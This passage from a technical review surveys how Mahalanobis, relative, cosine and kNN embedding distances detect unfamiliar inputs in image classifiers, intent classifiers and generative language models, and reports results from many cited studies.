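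None of these backbones has solved near-OOD detection. With the plain distance, DINOv2 accepted as familiar only 1.4% of the plant photographs from iNaturalist, but 42.4% of NINCO and 77.3% of SSB-Hard, whose classes closely resemble those of ImageNet. The lowest acceptance rate for any backbone on SSB-Hard was 58.3%.

### Accuracy is a poor guide

A more accurate backbone is not always better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, though developers usually look at accuracy first. In Janiak and colleagues' comparison, the large DeiT3 was 2.1 points more accurate than the large ViT, but its FPR95 with the plain distance was 11.3 points higher. A base-size ViT with an accuracy of only 78.5% had an FPR95 of 35.7%, slightly better than the large DeiT3. CSI gives a similar example from contrastive training. A simple classifier was 90.19% accurate on CSI's features and 90.48% accurate on ordinary contrastive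 features, although CSI's features were much better for detection.

Detection can get worse as accuracy rises. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) describes a study by Krumpl and colleagues of 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. Average AUROC over 21 detectors rose with accuracy up to the original training recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that raise accuracy by strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two images.

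Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured the degree of neural collapse in training features and used it to predict a shortlist of suitable detectors for each network, without using unfamiliar data for that network. They fitted the prediction rule on one type of network and tested it on another. The average gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best one available was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed choice. But a developer would still have to pick a detector from the shortlist, and these figures apply only to the best one on it.

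### Fine-tuning in both directions

Fine-tuning can greatly improve detection with the plain distance. With CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, fine-tuning Ren and colleagues' ViT on CIFAR-100 raised the plain distance's AUROC from 67.19% to 94.42%. The relative distance improved less, from 79.91% to 93.09%, because it already worked much better before fine-tuning.

The pretrained ViT had the necessary information. When Fort and colleagues plotted features from a similar network, sunflowers, turtles and automobiles already formed separate groups, but the automobiles did not stand out by their Mahalanobis distance to the familiar classes. This fits Ren and colleagues' conjecture that fine-tuning makes most directions informative. It is also compatible with Winkens and colleagues' argument. The features of a network trained from scratch on a few classes may contain too little information, while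 those of a broadly pretrained network may contain so much that the useful differences have little effect on the summed distance.

Fine-tuning for too long can undo the gain. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer, pretrained on DNA sequences, to recognise known bacteria, and tested it on other bacteria. The AUROC of the plain distance started at 48.46%, peaked at 77.49% early in fine-tuning, and ended at 55.87%, while that of the relative distance ended at 72.04%. A developer without unfamiliar examples could not have seen the peak to know when to stop.

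Janiak and colleagues' results include two backbones before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet, both already trained on ImageNet-21k labels. For the ViT, average FPR95 fell from 53.2% to 35.7% with the plain distance and from 39.8% to 37.6% with the relative one. For EVA-02, it fell from 56.5% to 40.8% with the plain distance but rose from 36.7% to 40.3% with the relative one. Scaling the features lowered the fine-tuned EVA-02's rate to 38.2%, still slightly worse than the 36.7% that the relative distance gave before fine-tuning. One possible reason is that narrowing the task from 21,000 classes to 1,000 removed distinctions that had helped to identify unfamiliar objects.

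Janiak and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning a whole network can distort its pretrained features and make it generalise worse to shifted data than training only a new last layer would. Training only the last layer leaves the earlier features unchanged, so the distances computed from them stay the same. A developer who needs full fine-tuning for accuracy could still keep the original backbone for detection, but would then have to run two networks.

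### Has the backbone already seen the unfamiliar classes?

Fort and colleagues counted automobiles as unfamiliar because CIFAR-100 has no automobile class. But ImageNet-21k has many classes of car, so the ViT had learned to recognise cars before it was trained on CIFAR-100. A model trained on images from across the web has probably seen almost every object in the usual test sets. One can therefore object that these tests measure how far an input lies from a chosen reference set, and that they reveal little about inputs that are new to the network itself.

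Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the names of the CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 classes but no training images from either dataset. CLIP separated the datasets with an AUROC of 94.8% by comparing how well each image matched the two lists of names. This works only because CLIP had already learned in pretraining what objects such as automobiles look like. *Three Towers* (2023), a study of similar image-text models, notes that such models learn about the familiar dataset only through its list of labels. Their scores measure how well an image fits those labels, rather than whether it resembles images the models have seen.

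The objection weakens the comparison between pretrained networks and those trained from scratch. For SSD, CSI and the method of Winkens and colleagues, the unfamiliar classes were absent from training. Some of the gap between their results and the 96.23% of the best ViT may come from pretraining on the test classes, and some from better features in general. Separating the two would require pretraining another network without those classes.

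However, seeing a class during pretraining is not enough to make it easy to detect as unfamiliar. SSB-Hard takes its images from ImageNet-21k, so the large ViT had learned from labelled examples of these classes. With the plain distance, it still accepted 60.7% of the SSB-Hard images as familiar.

For many applications, distance from a reference set is what the developer needs. A food classifier that receives a selfie should reject it, even if its backbone was trained on millions of selfies, because none of its labels is correct. Winkens and colleagues argue more generally that what counts as out-of-distribution depends on the task. If two developers use the same backbone with different reference sets, one detector may flag a photograph of a car as unfamiliar while the other accepts it. Both results are correct if they reflect what each classifier can label.

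Pretraining may not help a detector recognize inputs unlike anything in the pretraining data, such as images from a new kind of medical scanner. The network hasn't learned which differences matter in such images, and it may map them close to familiar ones. A high AUROC on photographs of common objects is weak evidence that the detector will catch these inputs, so a developer who expects them has to test it on data that was probably not in the pretraining set.

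## Embedding distance in text classifiers

Suppose a bank's chat assistant recognises 77 intents, such as reporting a lost card or asking about an exchange rate, and a customer asks for help with a mortgage. The classifier has to choose one of the 77, so the assistant may act on the wrong intent. The distance scores developed for images can catch such requests, but each sentence must first be converted into a single vector. The unfamiliar request is also likely to be in the same style as the familiar ones, which makes it a near-OOD input.

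### From a sentence to one vector

A text transformer such as BERT, or its successor RoBERTa, splits a sentence into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a vector for every token at every layer. Developers usually represent the sentence by the last-layer vector of a special token placed before the first word. They normally attach the classifier to this vector, so fine-tuning adjusts it to separate the known classes and may remove other information.

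The alternatives are to average over all tokens, over several layers, or both. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022) compared them on a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The unfamiliar texts were newsgroup posts, and the score was the Mahalanobis distance.

| Sentence vector | AUROC (%) |
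|---|---|
| First token, last layer | 90.48 |
| Average of tokens, last layer | 93.17 |
| First token, average of 12 layers | 94.34 |
| Average of tokens, first and last layers | 98.65 |
| Average of tokens and of 12 layers | 99.99 |

Across four familiar datasets, averaging over both tokens and layers lowered the mean FPR95 from 17.42% to 3.12%. The average seems to retain information that the classifier doesn't need. When Chen and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict a sentence's length from its vector, accuracy was 48.63% with the usual vector and 91.31% with the full average. Length is of little use for judging whether a review is positive, but it helps distinguish a newsgroup post from a single sentence.

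Averaging can also lose information. If one feature has the values −5 and 5 for two tokens, its average is 0, the same as if both values were 0. *AP-OOD* (2026) therefore starts from the Mahalanobis distance on averaged token vectors but replaces the plain average with attention pooling, which can give tokens different weights.

In language models that generate text, each token's vector depends only on the tokens before it, so the first token's vector cannot summarise the sentence. *SPILL* (2025) instead uses prompts to obtain a vector that does. One prompt asks the model for the user's intent in one word, so that the vector at the end of the prompt reflects that intent. Another repeats the request, so that the tokens in the second copy can draw on the whole sentence. *SPILL* aims to group requests by intent, not to reject them.

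### Requests outside the list of intents

In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on the 150 intents of CLINC150 and tested it on the dataset's out-of-scope requests. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 98.4% and an FPR95 of 7.3%, compared with 97.1% and 12.5% for softmax confidence. With a convolutional network built on older word vectors, the distance had an AUROC of only 95.2%. A likelihood ratio between two language models, one trained on corrupted text, had an AUROC of 91.4%.

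Fine-tuning gave the 150 intent classes average vectors that had almost the same length and were nearly at right angles to each other. Most requests pointed in almost the same direction as their class average. Familiar requests therefore varied mainly along about 150 directions, although the vectors have at least 768 entries. Unfamiliar requests stood out in the remaining directions, where familiar ones hardly varied. Podolskiy and colleagues did not find this pattern in the convolutional network or in RoBERTa before fine-tuning.

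Many of the remaining errors involved requests close to a known intent. CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages, and the detector wrongly accepted a request to read a friend's message. A bank's assistant that can freeze a card might accept a request to unfreeze one. Other errors came from the labels. The dataset lists a request for today's weather forecast as out of scope, although weather is one of its intents.

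Ren and colleagues measured the effect of fine-tuning directly, using BERT on the same dataset. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| BERT | Plain distance | Relative distance | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 75.48 | 91.98 | – |
| Fine-tuned on the intents | 97.92 | 97.62 | 96.99 |

BERT learns by predicting missing words, so its features contain a lot of information about wording and grammar that varies similarly in familiar and unfamiliar requests. The relative distance subtracts most of this variation. Fine-tuning on the intents appears to remove much of it from the features, so the two distances give similar results, as they did on the fine-tuned vision transformer.

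The pattern that Podolskiy and colleagues found may also explain why the plain distance is 0.3 points ahead after fine-tuning, though a lead that small could be chance. With 150 intents, the relative distance can use at most 149 directions, so it probably leaves out many of those in which unfamiliar requests stand out.

### New topics and new classes

*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) seems to contradict the CLINC150 result, because it reports nearly perfect detection without fine-tuning. The familiar data were posts from 20 newsgroups, and the unfamiliar data came from seven other datasets, including film reviews, image captions and CLINC150's out-of-scope requests. With an unmodified RoBERTa, the plain Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 0% on six of the seven datasets and 1.2% on the other. On RTE, a set of sentence pairs from news and Wikipedia, even the best of the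 paper's three fine-tuning methods had an FPR95 of 24.8%.

The result reversed on a collection of news items split by class, with some classes treated as unfamiliar. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 55.0% to 87.7% for the plain distance and from 81.6% to 92.5% for kNN distance.

The angles between feature vectors explain the reversal. In the unmodified model, the averages of the news classes were about 3° apart, while a typical item was 9° from the average of its own class. The news items therefore formed one tight cluster with overlapping classes. A text from another domain falls outside this cluster, but a news item from a new class falls inside it. After one pass of fine-tuning, the class averages were 89° apart and a typical item was 34° from its own, which left enough space between the known classes that new ones could be distinguished.

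Fine-tuning makes a change of domain harder to detect because the model starts to place texts from other domains near or between its class clusters. With one fine-tuning method, the AUROC on RTE fell from 95.5% after one pass through the training data to 91.9% after ten.

CLINC150's out-of-scope requests are written in the same style as its familiar ones, so they resemble new classes more than a new domain to a detector fitted to the 150 intents. The unmodified model that separates them perfectly from newsgroup posts can therefore still have trouble separating them from familiar requests. A bank could use an unmodified model to detect that a customer has pasted in a news article, but it would need fine-tuned features to recognise the mortgage request reliably.

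Keeping the pretrained features and training only a new last layer would avoid the trade-off, but it made the classifier much less accurate. On the newsgroup posts, accuracy was about 61% after 100 passes, compared with 86% after ten passes of full fine-tuning.

Uppaal and colleagues also varied k for kNN distance. Using only the nearest neighbour (k = 1) worked best, and detection with fine-tuned models got worse once k reached the number of training examples per class, which was between 400 and 600. This confirms that a large k is risky when classes are small.

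### Contrastive fine-tuning

Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, tried to improve fine-tuning by adding a loss that tightens classes and separates them. Two texts i and p of the same class add

‖hᵢ − hₚ‖²

to the loss, where h is the sentence vector. Two texts i and n of different classes add

max(0, ξ − ‖hᵢ − hₙ‖²).

The margin ξ is the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class in the current batch. If the same-class pairs have squared distances of 4 and 9, ξ is 9. A pair from different classes with a squared distance of 6 then adds 3, and one with a squared distance of 12 adds nothing.

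With a large RoBERTa and four familiar datasets, the margin loss lowered the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance from 7.3% to 1.7% and hardly changed classification accuracy. The standard contrastive loss with labels raised the FPR95 to 10.5%. Zhou and colleagues argue that this loss hardly separates classes any further once their similarities differ by a certain amount.

The unfamiliar texts in this comparison came from other tasks. When Zhou and colleagues withheld one class of a dataset and used it as the unfamiliar data, the margin loss raised the AUROC only from 77.2% to 78.5% on newsgroup posts and from 75.5% to 76.6% on a set of questions. On the questions, FPR95 worsened from 56.1% to 61.3%. Contrastive fine-tuning thus helped most with changes of domain, which an unmodified model can often detect. In Uppaal and colleagues' tests, a model fine-tuned with Zhou and colleagues'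 method had an FPR95 of 31.2% on RTE, compared with 0% for the unmodified model.

### Background and semantic shift

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide a text's features into semantic features s, which depend on the label, and background features b, which do not. In a review, "beautifully" is a semantic feature because it suggests a positive label, while "movie" or "book" is a background feature. A change from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift, the text equivalent of a covariate shift. A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking assistant is a semantic shift.

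If s and b are independent, and b is also independent of the label y, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x) ∝ p(s | y) p(y).

The background cancels out, so an ideal classifier's confidence doesn't depend on it. The likelihood p(x) = p(s) p(b) depends on both the semantic part s and the background part b, but if most of a text is background, changing a few semantic features may have little effect on the likelihood.

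Arora and colleagues tested this on 14 pairs of datasets. They computed likelihood with GPT-2, a small language model that they fine-tuned on the familiar texts, and averaged it per token so that long texts would not automatically score as less likely. The classifier score was RoBERTa's softmax confidence. Likelihood did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts, and softmax confidence did better on both semantic shifts.

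Chen and colleagues later tested the Mahalanobis distance on two of these pairs. The table gives AUROC in percent. IMDB's longer film reviews are the background shift.

| Score | SST-2 and IMDB | Five news classes and the rest (semantic) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 likelihood | 97.9 | 60.2 |
| Softmax confidence | 66.2 | 78.9 |
| Distance, first token of last layer | 69.86 | 83.41 |
| Distance, average of tokens and layers | 97.57 | 83.83 |

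The distance computed from the usual sentence vector behaves much like softmax confidence, which makes sense because both depend on features that fine-tuning has shaped for classification. Averaging over tokens and layers makes the distance about as sensitive to changes in background as the likelihood is. It barely improves detection of new classes, raising the AUROC on CLINC150 from 97.58% to 97.88%.

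Greater sensitivity to background is not always useful. A sentiment classifier that Arora and colleagues trained on SST-2 was 93.8% accurate on SST-2 and 94.4% accurate on Yelp business reviews. Likelihood separated the two sources with an AUROC of 98.7%, so a detector based on it would reject thousands of reviews that the classifier handles well. A warning would be justified in other cases, such as when a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another dropped from 90.1% accuracy to 67.5% on sentence pairs from RTE.

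A change of domain can also be easy to detect from vocabulary alone. Arora and colleagues trained a logistic regression on word counts from labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar texts. Its AUROC was at least 96.7% on all 12 background shifts but only 72.0% on the news classes. Near-perfect detection of a new domain is therefore weak evidence that a detector responds to meaning.

Likelihood also fails on repetitive text, much as it does on smooth images, because repeated text is easy to predict. When the unfamiliar inputs were sentence pairs with "and true is true" appended five times, the AUROC of the likelihood was 19.6%, so the language model usually rated the padded text as more likely than normal text.

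### Recent results on banking requests

Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, used a small sentence-embedding model without fine-tuning it. MiniLM has 22 million parameters and turns each request into a vector of 384 features. After scaling the vectors to unit length, they split the training requests of each intent into two clusters, because customers can express the same intent in quite different words. Each cluster c has its own radius,

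r_c = μ_c + λσ_c,

where μ_c and σ_c are the average and standard deviation of the distances from its requests to its centre. The detector accepts a new request if it falls within the radius of at least one cluster. The distance is a Mahalanobis distance that uses only the variance of each feature, since a cluster of around 50 requests is too small to estimate a full covariance matrix.

They tested the detector on Banking77, a dataset of customer requests covering 77 banking intents, and treated some of the intents as unknown. The F1 score for unknown requests is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged requests that are unknown and the share of unknown requests that the detector flags. The F1 score for known intents measures how well the whole system identifies them. DA-ADB, from 2023, was the best earlier method in the comparison at finding unknown requests.

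| Share of intents known | Unknown F1, DA-ADB | Unknown F1, Xu and colleagues | Known F1, DA-ADB | Known F1, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 86.57 | 93.99 | 73.05 | 75.83 |
| 50% | 79.93 | 88.23 | 82.54 | 74.90 |
| 75% | 69.37 | 86.49 | 85.93 | 70.28 |

Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on how common unknown requests are. If all intents are equally common and a quarter are known, a detector that flags every request gets an unknown F1 of 86%, about the same as DA-ADB's. With three quarters known, flagging everything gives 40%, so the new detector's 86.49% there is more impressive than its 93.99% in the first row.

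The improvement came with a much lower F1 for known intents when at least half of the intents were known. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower score to the separate models that classify accepted requests, which a developer could replace. They also used some out-of-scope requests to choose λ. *DROID* (2025) combines two representations of each request. With 75% of the intents known, one configuration reached 88.13% for unknown intents and 89.04% for known ones. That configuration also relied on examples of what to reject, using 100 outliers from other domains and 100 synthetic ones.

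Detection can get harder as an assistant learns more intents. On CLINC150, Talur and colleagues found that increasing the number of known intents from 3 to 20 brought unfamiliar requests 20% closer to the nearest class average. A bank that adds intents to its assistant should therefore set the threshold again.

Even with newer embeddings, distance does not reliably detect every kind of unwanted text. *Trust The Typical* (2026) reports AUROCs of about 80% to 84% for kNN distance on text embeddings in toxic-language benchmarks, but FPR95 was typically above 80%. Toxic messages can be about ordinary topics and use mostly ordinary words, so many probably lie close to harmless ones.

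## Embedding distance in language models that generate text

A model that writes text can produce any sequence of words, so a detector has no fixed classes to average. It can still compare a new prompt's feature vector with the average for a collection of familiar texts, but choosing that collection is difficult. *AP-OOD* lists several obstacles for large language models. Companies often keep their training data secret, and the data cover so much that texts unlike any of them are hard to find. Training also runs through several phases with different data, and it is unclear which one defines "familiar". In practice, developers measure distance from a reference set they choose for the task.

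The model computes a feature vector for every token it writes, so a detector can check the answer for unfamiliarity as well as the prompt.

The usual baseline is perplexity, which measures how surprising the model finds its own output. If p_t is the probability the model gave to the t-th of T tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) ∑ log p_t).

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if the model had chosen each token from four equally likely ones. Perplexity is the counterpart of a classifier's softmax confidence, except that low perplexity means high confidence.

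### Summaries and translations

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) adapted the relative Mahalanobis distance to models that summarise or translate. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries, and trained a smaller model to translate English into French. In both models, an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. The input vector z is the average of the encoder's last-layer vectors over all input tokens, and the output vector w is the average of the decoder's last-layer vectors over all output tokens.

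The developer fits one Gaussian to the input vectors of the training texts and a second to the output vectors of their reference summaries or translations. With classifiers, the relative distance subtracts the distance to a Gaussian fitted to all training features. Without class labels, this would subtract the distance from itself and always give zero. Ren, Luo and colleagues therefore fit the background Gaussian to a broad collection of web text:

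R(z) = D²(z; μ, Σ) − D²(z; μ₀, Σ₀),

where μ and Σ come from the training texts and μ₀ and Σ₀ from the web text. A high score means that the input looks more like general web text than like the training texts. For outputs, the background consists of what the model itself writes when given web text, so it also captures the model's typical failures on unfamiliar input.

The table gives AUROC in percent. The first five rows concern summaries and the others translations.

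| Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity | Plain distance, input | Relative distance, input | Relative distance, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4 | 65.1 | 82.8 | 95.8 |
| Articles from 38 publishers | 66.5 | 79.9 | 93.0 | 96.2 |
| Reddit stories | 90.9 | 97.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Forum discussions | 80.0 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| Chat dialogues | 85.1 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| News from another year's test | 57.0 | 53.4 | 79.8 | 78.6 |
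| Koran | 65.7 | 73.7 | 95.7 | 93.9 |
| IT manuals and similar texts | 34.3 | 82.8 | 95.9 | 95.1 |
| Legal texts | 39.2 | 51.1 | 38.9 | 35.5 |

Perplexity did worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles because the model was more confident in its summaries of them than in its summaries of BBC articles. In one common failure, the model sometimes summarized a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted." A stock sentence like this is useless as a summary, but it can have a low perplexity because each word is easy to predict.

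None of the scores marked the legal texts as unfamiliar. Their vocabulary overlapped more with the training data than that of any other test set, and 48.8% of their distinct words also occurred there. The model also translated them best, so accepting them did no harm.

The choice of background text mattered little. When Ren, Luo and colleagues replaced the web sentences used for translation with ones from another web collection, the test sets kept the same order of unfamiliarity. They also trained a logistic regression to separate training texts from web text, which detected CNN and Daily Mail articles almost perfectly from the input (99.7%) but gave news and chat dialogues similar scores. The relative distance placed other publishers' news between BBC articles and chats, which is more useful if the model can still summarise that news acceptably.

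*AP-OOD* repeated the summarisation test with weighted averages of the token vectors. With input vectors, this method lowered the average FPR95 over four unfamiliar datasets from 39.69% for the plain distance to 4.67%. On CNN and Daily Mail articles alone, FPR95 fell from 92.16% to 12.88%. On translation, it fell only from 80.49% to 75.25%, so the detector still accepted three quarters of the unfamiliar sentences.

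Perplexity also did far better in that translation test than in the earlier one by Ren, Luo and colleagues, with an AUROC on IT texts of 91.3% compared with 34.3%. Both groups trained the same type of translation model on the same data, but one trained for 100,000 steps and the other for two million. It is unknown whether this explains the reversal, but the reversal makes perplexity hard to trust as a detector without a test on the model in question. *AP-OOD* suggests that perplexity may suit translation better than summarisation because a sentence has few good translations, which makes low confidence informative. An article has many good summaries, so a model may have low confidence in each even when it could write any of them well.

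### Large language models and cosine distance

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested LLaMA, a family of general-purpose language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They used the last token's vector as the sentence vector, because only that vector is computed from the whole sentence. Without fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis distance separated film reviews or newsgroup posts from other kinds of text with an AUROC of at least 99.1% at every model size.

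Near-OOD requests were harder to detect. With half of CLINC150's banking intents as the familiar data and the other half as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 89.6% for the smallest model, 90.5% and 89.5% for the two middle sizes, and 95.1% for the largest. Most of the improvement came with the largest model.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues recommend cosine distance, which compares only the directions of feature vectors. The detector scores a new request by its highest cosine similarity to any stored familiar example. This gives the same ranking as kNN distance with unit-length vectors and k = 1. The researchers attribute the method's success to how LLaMA's features are spread. The average cosine similarity between two CLINC150 requests was 0.999 in RoBERTa (an angle of less than 3°) and 0.47 in the smallest LLaMA (about 62°). If nearly all vectors point the same way, the detector has to rely on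 small differences in angle to tell familiar requests from unfamiliar ones.

This explanation is only partly convincing. LLaMA's features are more evenly spread than RoBERTa's, but a completely even spread would give an average cosine similarity near zero. A narrow spread doesn't rule out good detection either, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. With newsgroup posts as the familiar data, cosine distance on an unmodified RoBERTa reached 99.8%, the same as the Mahalanobis distance.

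The clearest advantage of cosine distance is that it needs few examples. Liu, Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on different numbers of examples to write the name of the correct banking intent. The table gives AUROC in percent for the unfamiliar banking intents.

| Examples per intent | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 90.5 |
| 5 | 86.3 | 96.2 |
| 10 | 93.7 | 96.8 |
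| All | 95.8 | 96.4 |

With one example per intent, each example is its own class average, so all deviations from the averages are zero and a covariance cannot be estimated. Cosine distance needs no covariance, and its lead almost disappears once there are enough examples to estimate one.

The fine-tuning method also affects detection. Training LLaMA to write the label as text preserved detection better than replacing its output layer with a classifier. When LLaMA was trained to write the label, the familiar texts formed separate clusters, and texts from other sources stayed clearly apart from them.

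### Mathematical reasoning

Distances between sentence vectors work poorly when the answers are numbers, because very different problems can have the same answer and even different numbers share most of their tokens. *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 1 + 3 and the integral of x from 1 to 3, which both equal 4. In samples of about 5,000 to 6,000 output tokens, mathematical answers used 58 distinct tokens on average, compared with about 2,000 for translations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this crowding of the output features "pattern collapse".

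Features of the question are not much better. A sentence-embedding model gave "2+3+4=?" a cosine similarity of 0.65 with "8-0+9=?" but 0.83 with "x^2\*y^3\*x^4=?", although the first pair is much closer mathematically.

Their detector instead follows how the output vector changes from layer to layer. The developer fits a Gaussian to the familiar examples at each layer. For a new problem, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance D²_l at every layer l and averages the size of the changes:

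S = (1/L) ∑ |D²_l − D²_{l−1}|, summed over the L layers.

Suppose the distances of a familiar problem at four successive layers are 100, 104, 102 and 103, and those of an unfamiliar one are 100, 130, 90 and 103. Both end at 103, so a detector that uses only the last layer cannot separate them. The average absolute change from one layer to the next is 2.3 for the familiar problem and 27.7 for the unfamiliar one.

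The idea came from plots of a 32-layer Llama 2 model fine-tuned on simple arithmetic word problems. Up to about the 20th layer, the output vectors changed little for all problems. The changes then grew, but they soon became small again for familiar problems and stayed large for unfamiliar ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the model's answer becoming fixed earlier when the problem is familiar.

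With the same model, the trajectory score had an AUROC of 98.8% for competition problems from fields such as algebra and geometry, compared with 85.6% for perplexity and 75.9% for the distance of the input vector. For other collections of word problems, its AUROC was 92.6%, and no other method exceeded 60.3%. A smoothed version of the score, meant to reduce the effect of outliers, dropped to 57.0% on these word problems, although it improved the far-OOD results on a smaller model. The method can work, but the familiar dataset contained only 600 problems, so it is unclear how widely the method applies.

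Detecting unfamiliar problems well did not make a score good at predicting wrong answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared each score with whether the answer was correct, using Kendall's rank correlation, where 0 means no relation. The correlation reached about 0.16 for the trajectory score and at most 0.08 for the others. Low values are partly expected, because an answer is only right or wrong and these models got most problems wrong, but unfamiliarity and error were still clearly different in this test.

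### Deciding when to withhold an output

A model may handle some unfamiliar inputs well, so rejecting all of them would be wasteful. Ren, Luo and colleagues therefore studied selective generation, in which the system shows an output only if its predicted quality is high enough. To measure the quality of summaries, they had people rate them from 1 to 5, using 100 articles or conversations from each of four sources. The normalised averages correspond to ratings of about 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chat dialogues. For translations, they used BLEURT, an automatic measure trained to match human judgements.

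Perplexity predicted quality reasonably well on familiar texts but less well under distribution shift. Its Kendall correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.256 on BBC articles to 0.068 on chat dialogues. The table reverses the signs of scores where necessary, so a higher correlation is always better.

| Score | Summaries, familiar | Summaries, all | Translations, familiar | Translations, all |
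|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Relative distance, input | 0.015 | 0.336 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Perplexity and output distance | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |

The last row adds each summary's percentile ranks for perplexity and distance. A summary at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for distance has a combined score of 115. Another summary at the 60th and 40th percentiles scores 100, so the system would withhold the first summary sooner, although the model was more confident in it. A linear regression trained on automatic quality scores for a tenth of the data did about equally well (0.422 for all summaries), but computing the ranks requires no quality scores.

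The input distance's correlation of 0.336 with the ratings comes almost entirely from differences between sources. Within any one source, the correlation was between −0.03 and 0.13. The input distance can identify chat dialogues, which this model summarises badly, but it gives little indication of which BBC summaries are poor. The output distance was a better guide to the quality of individual summaries for unfamiliar inputs, with correlations of 0.214 on Reddit stories and 0.314 on chats.

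When Ren, Luo and colleagues withheld the worst-scoring outputs first, the remaining outputs had the highest average quality with the combined score at almost every abstention rate. Distance alone beat perplexity at almost every rate for summaries. For translations, it did so only when the system withheld more than 65% of outputs, which is too many for most applications. Three of the four sources in the human evaluation were unfamiliar, so a system that receives mostly familiar texts would gain less from adding distance to perplexity.

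### Distances for individual tokens

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, found that averaged sentence vectors mostly fail to identify wrong answers from current language models. With Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, rejecting answers by the distance of these vectors was usually no better than rejecting them at random.

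They changed the method by computing a distance for every token before averaging and by fitting the Gaussians only to answers that had turned out well.

1. The developer collects the model's answers to a set of prompts and scores their quality, for example by comparing them with known correct answers.
2. At each layer, the developer computes the average and covariance of the token vectors from the good answers.
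3. For a new answer, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance of each token at each layer, then averages over the tokens. This gives one number per layer.
4. The detector compresses these numbers to ten, and a linear regression turns them into a prediction of the answer's quality.

The developer fits the Gaussians on one half of the data and the regression on the other. The relative version, which usually worked better, also subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian. Middle layers tended to be the most informative. Restricting the reference set to good answers was important, and on two datasets it improved the results by 0.2 to 0.3 on the scale used below.

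With this restriction, the distance measures how much a new answer differs from correct answers, whereas a detector fitted to all answers measures how unusual the new answer is. The regression then learns directly from examples of good and bad answers, so the method no longer tests only familiarity.

The comparison uses the prediction rejection ratio. The evaluator rejects answers one at a time, starting with the most doubtful, and tracks the average quality of the rest. The ratio is 0 if this does no better than random rejection and 1 if it does as well as rejecting the worst answers first. The table shows results for Llama 3.1. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. SAR also uses several samples and gives more weight to the words that matter most for the meaning.

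| Score | TruthfulQA | CoQA | SciQ | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.277 | 0.450 | 0.582 | 0.687 | 0.380 | 0.405 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.171 | 0.416 | 0.466 | 0.669 | 0.424 | 0.220 |
| SAR | 0.105 | 0.465 | 0.440 | 0.710 | 0.455 | 0.284 |
| Token distances | 0.251 | 0.324 | 0.542 | 0.394 | 0.606 | 0.504 |
| Token distances and probability | 0.353 | 0.419 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.642 | 0.816 |

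The distances helped most on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They were much weaker than the answer's probability on TriviaQA, where answers are short facts. Adding probability to the regression fixed this weakness, but the combination was still slightly worse than probability alone on CoQA and SciQ, which test reading comprehension.

The embedding method added 5% to 8% to the time needed to generate an answer, while the sampling methods added more than 300%. The embedding method needs scored answers, but a few hundred were often nearly as good as several thousand.

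The larger concern is that the regression can transfer poorly to new datasets, making the detector unreliable on the unfamiliar inputs it is meant to flag. When Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues trained it on every dataset except the one used for testing, the combined score fell from 0.353 to 0.122 on TruthfulQA, below the 0.277 of plain probability. On MMLU it fell from 0.816 to 0.681, still well above plain probability. A different way of combining the regression's output with probability was steadier, scoring 0.283 on TruthfulQA and 0.770 on MMLU.

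### Hallucination detection without training data

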